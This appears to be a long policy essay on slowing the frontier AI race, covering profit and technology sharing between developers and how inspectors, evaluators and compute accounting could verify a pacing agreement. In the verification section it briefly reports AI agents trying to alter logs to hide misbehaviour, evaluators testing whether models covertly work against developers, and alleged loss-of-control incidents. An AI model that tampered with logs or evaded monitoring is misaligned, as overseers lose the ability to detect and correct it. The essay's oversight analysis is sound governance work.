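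These estimates are about China, but the closest competitor outside an agreement could be American. If all the leading developers but one halted for six weeks, and the other was three weeks behind them but kept working at its normal speed, it would be three weeks ahead when the halt ended. An agreement that leaves out a close rival can therefore fail long before Chinese developers become a concern, so Zuckerberg's reluctance matters more than Meta's present position suggests.

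### Opposition in Washington and Beijing

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". If Trump is right that a small lead will decide everything, any halt is risky. But the arithmetic above suggests that American developers could slow down modestly without losing their lead, particularly if they also made their models harder to copy. His argument also depends on whoever finishes first being able to control what they have built, which the people calling for a slowdown doubt.

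His opposition makes a legal requirement unlikely for now, though companies could still pause on their own. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that after the November elections Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives. If all of them supported a pacing bill, they would need four Republican senators to pass it. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Public opinion is more favourable, since 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think too slowly. Wiblin expects Congress to have more success with popular measures such as protecting model weights from theft. Protecting weights would help a later slowdown by making the lead last longer.

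Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's proposal as a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly on the most advanced AI and to exclude China from governing the technology.

The proposal gives China some grounds for this complaint. Amodei does want international coordination, but he first describes an agreement among democratic countries. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. To China, this looks like a request to accept second place permanently. In the plan, the restrictions lengthen American developers' lead, which gives them more time to use for safety. But a Chinese developer would have little reason to slow down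 unless it got something in return, such as chips, access to models or a say in the rules. Unlike an agreement among American companies, a treaty could offer these.

### Whether a slowdown protects the companies already ahead

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when he called for the slowdown. If every company stops for the same length of time, they stay in the same order, and the leader can keep selling the best product.

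Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show whether the slowdown hurt the company. Anthropic has probably made at least one real sacrifice, since Amodei says it lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June.

The form of the limit matters more than sincerity. An equal halt preserves the leader's advantage, while a common ceiling on capability shrinks it. If one company reaches the ceiling in January and another in March, the leader has to wait while its rival closes the gap. Smaller companies should therefore prefer a ceiling, unless only the largest can afford the safety work needed to pass it. The leader will resist, so it might need something in return, perhaps a share of what the others earn while it waits. Fist and colleagues would also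 rule out any measure that tends to concentrate power in a few companies or puts the more cautious ones at a disadvantage. By that standard, a group of leading companies shouldn't write the limits alone.

### Whether pacing is slow enough

Lifland objects that Amodei's plan is much too weak. Amodei believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks developers can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. No American lead over China is that long, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

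He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, American developers would resume research, moving as slowly as they could without losing. *AI 2040*, a plan by Lifland's organisation, describes a joint pause of a couple of years with strict measures against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's picture of world leaders working together to a fairy tale, but describes the plan as far from hostile to AI.

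People who support a global pause also disagree about whether one company or country should stop first. The writer Scott Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. He argues that if careful developers stop on their own, less careful ones will build the most powerful systems. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resignations and public warnings clearly influence others.

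Much of this disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, American developers could gain part of that time on their own. If they had a lead of 6.5 months and outsiders worked at half their normal speed, they could halt for 13 months before losing the lead. If the safety work takes ten years, even outsiders working at a tenth of their normal speed would make 12 months of progress during a halt that long, which is more than most estimates of the present lead.

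## Sharing the gains and the technology

A developer that slows down gives up money and influence, and its rivals could compensate it for that loss. Developers could also agree in advance that the most successful one will share part of its earnings or technology with the others. Losing would then be less bad for each of them, so they would have less reason to take risks to win.

Sharing can support either one leading project or safety among several developers. A trailing developer that expects a share of the leader's profits has less to lose by stepping aside. If nobody steps aside, the same promise makes it easier for them all to spend longer on testing, because the one that finishes second still gets something.

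*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each own a valuable business and compete for an additional prize. When the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, the developers put 50% of their computing power into raising capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When it makes up a quarter, they put in about 8%, and the chance falls to 49%.

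Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and they depend on how dangerous racing is. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the added danger from racing if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but 44% if the chance is 25%. The rest arises because each developer ignores the harm its haste does to the others, and a smaller prize doesn't change that.

### Paying the loser

Suppose two developers compete for a prize W, and each promises to pay the other a fraction s if it wins. The winner keeps (1 − s)W and the loser gets sW, so the gain from winning instead of losing is

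(1 − s)W − sW = (1 − 2s)W

The gain is 0.6W at s = 0.2 and zero at s = 0.5, where neither developer has a financial reason to hurry. In Abraham and colleagues' two-country example, where speeding up brings a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, a payment of more than a fifth of the winner's 10 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

Developers could also exchange shares in their companies. The table shows what a developer's owners, excluding its rival, would receive from a prize of 100. It assumes the loser's own business becomes worthless.

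| Arrangement | If their developer wins | If it loses | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The winner pays its rival 20% | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Each developer owns 20% of the other | 83 | 17 | 67 |
| The rival owns 20% of this developer, which owns none of the rival | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The winner gives 20% to the public | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Exchanging shares has a slightly weaker effect than a direct payment because the winner gets some of the money back through its stake in the loser. But each side can hand over its shares before the race ends, whereas a direct payment depends on the winner keeping its promise afterward.

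More rivals also weaken the effect. If the winner divides 20% among five losers, each gets 4%, and winning is still worth 0.76W more than losing.

The best time to agree is while nobody knows who will win. If both developers have an even chance, sharing leaves each one's expected share of the prize unchanged, so both gain from any reduction in danger. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 68% of the prize with sharing at s = 0.2, compared with 80% without it. If the chance of avoiding disaster were 75% without the agreement, the leader would benefit only if the agreement raised it above 88%.

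### Pledging the gains to the public

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate much of any profit so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce it. The donation rate would rise with profits, as in an income tax, but the brackets would depend on the size of the world economy. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion.

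| Profits as a share of world output | Share donated | Profits in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The company would owe $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. A company could already reach the lowest bracket that requires payment. Microsoft earned $36.6 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). If it earned that much every quarter for a year and world output were $120 trillion, it would owe about $260 million under such a clause.

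O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching $5 trillion in profits by 2060, and put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million. Their 10% discount rate should give a figure closer to $1 billion. Either way, they think American directors could lawfully approve the promise, much as they approve stock options that might later be worth billions. This argument weakens as AGI approaches, because a company with a 20% chance of such profits would promise at least 20 times as much.

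Some people would prefer that governments tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, but a company can sign a pledge without waiting for a legislature, and the pledged money can go to people in other countries.

A public pledge does less to slow a race than paying the loser does. It lowers the winner's prize to (1 − s)W, but the loser still receives nothing, so the winner would have to give away 40% to cut the gain from winning to 0.6W. The loser benefits only if it cares about the causes that receive the money.

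*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to donate winnings to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2, meaning an 80% chance of disaster, and everyone then pledges half of any winnings. If developers value a donated dollar at 60 cents, the leader raises its safety level to 0.32. If they see no value in the donation, the level stays at 0.2, because the pledge reduces both the reward for winning and what the winner would lose in a disaster, and in this model the two effects cancel. In Gan's model, a smaller prize does improve safety, because a disaster would also destroy the business each developer already has.

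With two developers in a moderately dangerous race, Bova and colleagues find that both would gain by pledging everything, as long as they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. They suggest that the pledge take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that nobody risks signing alone. They also find that developers would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, and conclude that the pledge is credible. But this finding applies only during the race. Once a developer has won safely, paying no longer protects it, so it needs some other reason to pay.

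OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. Its commercial arm capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that the October 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a 26% stake. The nonprofit may still become very rich, but it no longer has a claim to all profits above the cap. OpenAI made the change before it had earned the enormous profits the cap was meant for.

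### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader could also share technology with a rival that agrees not to build the most dangerous systems. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models this as a bargain between two states. Each can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Enough discoveries lead to transformative AI, but neither state knows how many it will take.

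Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to racing. As long as both keep it, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because the laggard copies things the leader has already tested.

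Whether a leader and a laggard can agree depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking, while a leader three discoveries ahead prefers to share nothing because it will probably win anyway. They can agree only when the gap is two discoveries. If ordinary AI advances are worth less than in this example, they can agree at any sufficiently large gap, since a distant laggard gains little by racing, but if those advances are worth too much, they can't agree at any gap.

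Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in their example from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it no longer fears a race enough. Profit sharing can therefore discourage technology sharing, since a generous payment to the loser makes losing less harmful and gives the leader less reason to share its discoveries.

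The leader could pay the laggard to stay out, but this can fail between states because no court can make the leader keep paying. A laggard that does no research falls further behind each year, and once it can't catch up, the leader can stop the payments. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement. Payment can still work if discoveries are rare, and in some cases only payment works.

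The laggard could break the agreement after receiving the technology, and would then start from a higher level than it could have reached alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing enough to close the gap could therefore lead the laggard to use a risky system too. *The IAEA Solution* also assumes that shared technology causes no further accidents, which is doubtful if the recipient has weaker safeguards.

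The draft doesn't appear to have been published in a journal, but Trager has since co-written a published paper with a related model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races for dangerous military technology are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. This supports arrangements that make a small lead less valuable.

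### What the nuclear bargain achieved

Stafford and Trager base their bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that no state should transfer nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many countries objected to a permanent division between those with nuclear weapons and those without, and some of them could have built a bomb within a few years. Starting in 1967, the superpowers revised the draft treaty to promise help with peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that accepted the help had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they weren't building weapons.

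In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them. The treaty probably helped limit the spread, but so did alliances in which a nuclear power protects its partners. Stafford and Trager also acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango denies the United States intended the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint.

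Civilian nuclear assistance may also have helped spread weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received it were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons. One of these studies found that countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most suppliers began to require countries to join nonproliferation agreements before receiving help. An AI developer offering technology should likewise obtain the other side's commitments and access for inspectors before handing anything over.

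The bargain is harder with AI because civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate. A country can run a power reactor on fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb, but a model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them.

A treaty like this could also support a single leading project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines such a treaty with a project led by the United States and its allies, which might eventually carry out all the largest training runs. Other countries would then depend on that project for any technology they had been promised.

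### Stakes that AI companies already hold

Several AI companies already own parts of their rivals. Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, down from 25% in June and about 27% after the 2025 restructuring, according to Infobae's report on the company's October filing. The Associated Press's *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026) valued the 27% stake at $135 billion. If OpenAI is now worth about $1.2 trillion, the 24% stake is worth nearly $290 billion.

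Microsoft also received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September, almost 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Part of this paid for cloud computing, and part was a share, reportedly 20%, of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft has commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, so it also receives technology without promising any restraint in return.

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own parts of Anthropic and also develop their own models. The percentage each company owns can change whenever Anthropic issues shares, so any agreement that states these percentages should use the latest filings.

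There is no public evidence that any of these stakes has slowed a developer. Google and Anthropic have continued to take first place from each other, and Ámbito notes that Microsoft and OpenAI increasingly compete for the same customers. The companies attributed their delays in 2026 to safety and security, not to a rival's interests. Nobody can observe whether they would have raced even harder without the stakes.

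These stakes give little reason to expect restraint. Microsoft gains if OpenAI wins, but OpenAI gets no matching share if Microsoft wins. Microsoft also earns more when OpenAI sells more and rents more computing power, so it has a financial incentive to favor growth. To encourage caution, each developer would have to hold a stake in the other that paid out only if the winner had passed agreed safety tests.

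### How sharing could fail

The winner might refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about companies that use accounting tricks or break the promise, and Bova and colleagues add that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts. Bostrom would rely on ordinary property law, which he thinks may be more durable than rules invented for AGI. He would also rely on shareholders around the world to defend that law.

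Even if the loser owns shares in the winner, the winner could avoid sharing its gains by moving its best system into a new company that the loser doesn't own, or by reinvesting all its earnings and never paying a dividend. The agreement should therefore cover any company that uses the winner's technology, and an independent trustee should hold the shares. Developers could also start making small payments from their current revenue, since a company that finds excuses not to pay 1% now will probably not pay 20% after building AGI.

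Sharing profit also doesn't reduce a developer's other motives for winning. Suppose a developer hopes to win 100 units, of which 60 are profit and 40 are power, fame and the chance to shape the technology. Paying the loser 20% of the profit reduces the gain from winning rather than losing to 0.6 × 60 + 40 = 76, compared with 60 if all 100 units were profit. Askell and colleagues argue that motives other than profit mostly favour responsible development, since employees and investors care about how products affect people. This seems right about ordinary products, but a founder who believes that only their own company can build AGI safely may hurry for that reason, and no payment would address the concern. A developer with this motive might care more about a veto over how the winner uses its AI.

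Sharing profits would relieve only the financial pressure to race. Developers may also hurry out of habit or because a rival does, as players tended to do in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Competition law may also prevent rivals from sharing profits.

Shared technology can also help people it wasn't meant for. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published everything it learned about raising capability, none could get ahead. The final stretch of development would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. However, the model leaves out deliberate misuse and foreign rivals, who could use the published work. Gan also points out that a delayed release gives its developer a temporary lead, so publication in practice would slow the race less than in the model.

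The leader could limit the risk by sharing only safety technology. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. But safety technology alone may not be worth enough to persuade a rival to give up its chance of winning.

Another option is to let the rival use a capable model on the leader's computers without receiving a copy. The leader could then block dangerous requests and cut off access if the rival broke the agreement. But it could also cut off access without cause once the rival had fallen too far behind to compete, which is the same problem that makes cash payments unreliable. To guard against this, the leader could give an independent body copies of older models to release to the rival if the leader withdrew access without cause. That body would have to protect the copies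 from theft and test them for dangerous capabilities before releasing any.

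## Checking that the others keep their word

A developer that slows down can't see whether its rivals are training faster than they agreed to, and one that shares technology can't see what the recipient does with it. Verification means gathering evidence of whether a promise is being kept, without relying on the word of whoever made it.

### Making a promise checkable

Suppose several developers agree to wait 60 days before using each new model to build the next one. An inspector couldn't check that promise as worded, because "new" and "build" are too vague. To make it checkable, the developers would have to work through five steps.

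1. State the promise in measurable terms. For example, for 60 days after a model finishes pretraining, no agent running on it may edit training code or start a training run, except on a listed safety project.
2. Choose what to observe. Access permissions show who could have used the model, and job logs show who did.
3. Choose who observes. A rival's engineers would know where to look but would learn too much. An independent assessor is less threatening. A government inspector may have the power to compel answers, but may know less about AI.
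4. Decide what the observer may disclose. The other developers need to know whether there was a breach, when it began and what the observer couldn't check. They don't need to know what the model can do.
5. Fix what follows a breach, before anyone knows who will commit one.

Logs are useful only if nobody can change them, and AI agents may now try to alter them. METR argued in October 2026 that, as AI systems start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, companies should treat their monitoring tools as critical to security. An outside party could hold a copy of the logs that neither the company nor its agents can edit.

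METR has also tried a way to handle disclosure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the companies' approval for the non-public facts it could release, and then published one report on all of them. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is launching a product, which makes it suitable for checking promises about internal use. However, a company can withhold embarrassing facts by claiming that they are secret.

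The penalties have to allow for false alarms. If each monthly inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, an honest developer has a 46% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. An agreement that ended at the first accusation wouldn't last long. A better rule would suspend the disputed work for ten days while different inspectors repeat the inspection.

### Five sources of evidence

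| Source | Promises it can check | What it misses | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Waiting periods, limits on internal use, a company's own safety rules | Work outside the agreed scope | Research methods, unreleased models and plans |
| Audits of safety documents | Claims that a model is safe enough to use or release | Whatever the company left out | Test results and details of safeguards |
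| Records of training compute | Limits on the size of training runs | Better methods, and runs that nobody recorded | The size and timing of runs, which help rivals estimate progress |
| Reports from chip and cloud suppliers | Limits on total computing power | What the chips are doing, and smuggled chips | Customers' purchases and expansion plans |
| Protected whistleblowers | Almost any promise | Breaches that few people know about | Whatever the employee reveals |

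Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while an AI company currently decides whom to admit and for how long. Evaluators also need time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

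Auditing a safety document requires less access, because the auditor is mostly testing an argument. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI that automates research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. An outside reviewer can therefore publicly reject a company's reasoning, though METR found only that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk to be low, not that the risk was high.

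Reviewers can also examine a test without repeating it. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to see how dangerous they could become. Repeating that work would have taken too many resources, so outside assessors reviewed the methods and results, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. Reviewing a test takes fewer resources than repeating it, but the reviewers have to assume that the results are genuine.

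A limit on training compute is easier to check because the inspector can use arithmetic. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed in training. It would need about 289 days to reach 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's design for an international project. Even at full speed, it would need 116 days. An inspector who has counted the chips therefore knows, without seeing any training records, that the developer can't exceed the limit within three months. A developer with a million chips could exceed it in 29 days at 40% of peak speed, so the inspector would also need to see its training records.

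In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers to report advanced models and large computing clusters. Reports from suppliers would let an inspector check a developer's declarations against what it bought. These reports would be less useful for checking Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, because they would largely come from Google itself.

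If managers deliberately hide a breach, employees may be the only people who can expose it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni adds that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators will miss things if staff don't dare to talk to them.

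California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as enacted in 2025, protects employees who handle safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Outside evaluators aren't on that list. Developers could close this gap by agreeing that staff may speak privately to evaluators about anything within an inspection's scope.

### Why an 88% chance of detection can mislead

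Suppose an inspector visits every month and, if a breach is under way, has a 0.3 chance of finding it. If each visit is independent of the others, the inspector misses a six-month breach with probability 0.7⁶, about 12%. The chance of catching it is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

That helps little if the first month is enough to gain the lead, as it could be among the American developers. There is a 70% chance that nobody will have noticed the breach by then. Raising the chance of detection within the month to 88% would take six independent inspections, or about one every five days.

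A short breach also calls for a larger penalty. If a breach is worth 10 units and the developer keeps them even when caught, the penalty has to be more than about 11 units (10/0.88) to deter a six-month breach and more than about 33 (10/0.3) to deter a one-month breach.

The visits probably won't be independent, since an inspector who overlooks a data centre in January is likely to overlook it in February. Suppose half of all breaches happen where the inspector never looks, and on each visit the inspector has a 0.6 chance of finding any given breach in the other half. The inspector still finds 30% of breaches on the first visit, on average, but further visits add much less. In the extreme case, where every visit misses the same breaches, the inspector finds 30% on the first visit and never finds the rest.

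| Length of breach | Independent visits | Half of breaches out of sight | Every visit has the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 months | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| 6 months | 88% | 50% | 30% |
| 12 months | 99% | 50% | 30% |

With half of the breaches hidden from the inspector, doubling the number of visits over six months would raise the chance of detection by less than one percentage point. Reports from employees would help much more. If employees had a 40% chance of reporting any breach within the six months, regardless of what the inspector found, the chance of detection would rise from 50% to 70%.

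### Who has let evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture first, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

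In October Anthropic gave METR access on stronger terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

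Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter for a pacing agreement, because a better architecture can raise capability without more computing power. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

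OpenAI's first trial, from 21 July to 11 August, was smaller. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they haven't verified the repairs OpenAI says it made.

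In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, on terms that thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out in detail:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could covertly work against their developers. It can publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
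- METR chooses what to investigate, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to.

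thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An inspector under a pacing agreement would have exactly that job. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which covers the company's practices, is a better model for one.

### Voluntary, proposed and binding rules

| Rule | Status | What outsiders would check | Who chooses them |
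|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Voluntary | Whatever each agreement covers | The company |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Whether safety measures keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The government would license the verifiers |
| State frontier laws, including those of California and Illinois | Binding | Varies; SB 53 as enacted in 2025 requires no audit | In California, the company, if it uses any |

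The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check the monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

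The external auditor is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. A company could pass such an audit while training as fast as it liked, so the Accord does little to verify a slowdown. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. The signatories expect to meet to develop standards, and they accept that turning the steps into law may make sense.

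The FRONTIER Act would legally require an independent organisation to determine whether a company's safety protocols keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports this provision but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Representatives of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and its requirements vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

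Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, explains that the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Competition might improve the verifiers' methods, but it could also tempt them to win customers by being lenient, and revoking a licence only helps once somebody has noticed the problem. Even Fathom wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verifiers are truly independent.

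Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

Companies can't abandon a state law as they can a pledge, but such a law doesn't always require an audit. SB 53, as enacted, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors, but lets them decide how much to use them. An audit requirement in Illinois would be more useful to rivals than a voluntary audit, as long as the company couldn't pick a lenient auditor or keep the result to itself.

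States can also act after an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general claimed the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

### Evaluators who depend on the company

An evaluator that depends on a company's money has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments, but for now it is paying Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies also have a joint business group.

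On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, that the evaluators do no other significant business with those companies, and that their pay doesn't depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but its managers would still have to explain the loss.

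METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. But David Sacks, the former White House adviser, questions its independence because of its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff.

An evaluator that takes no money from a company still depends on the company for access. If the evaluator publishes something damaging, the company can refuse to renew the arrangement or narrow its scope next time. The developers could avoid this by paying into a common fund and letting an independent board assign evaluators to each of them for two or three years, so that an evaluator would not lose access for being strict.

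The board shouldn't send the same evaluator to every company, though. One team with one set of methods would tend to miss the same kind of breach at each of them. It would also hold several developers' secrets at once, making it a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

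### Developers in rival states

Checking a developer in a rival country is much harder. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, its documentation didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* accepts that DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders had no way to know. Anyone could download v3.2, and outsiders would know far less about a model that a Chinese or American company used only internally.

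China and the United States are each unlikely to let the other's evaluators read their developers' code. An employee who reported a breach to a foreign government could go to prison. A treaty would therefore have to rely much more on monitoring chips, buildings and electricity.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They list about 400 research questions on AI governance, including which computing power governments would need to monitor after a halt and how they could tell that no one was using known chips to violate it.

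Undeclared chips are easier to find when many of them are at one site. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 of them would need 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images and electricity records could help inspectors find a site of that size. The same chips split across ten sites of 15 megawatts each would be harder to find, so inspectors would also need sales records from chipmakers.

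For declared chips, inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing without learning how to copy it. One option is for the chips to save occasional snapshots of the model's weights. The developer would declare how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched the snapshots. But the host government controls the building and could tamper with the chips, so the two sides would also have to agree on hardware that neither could secretly alter.

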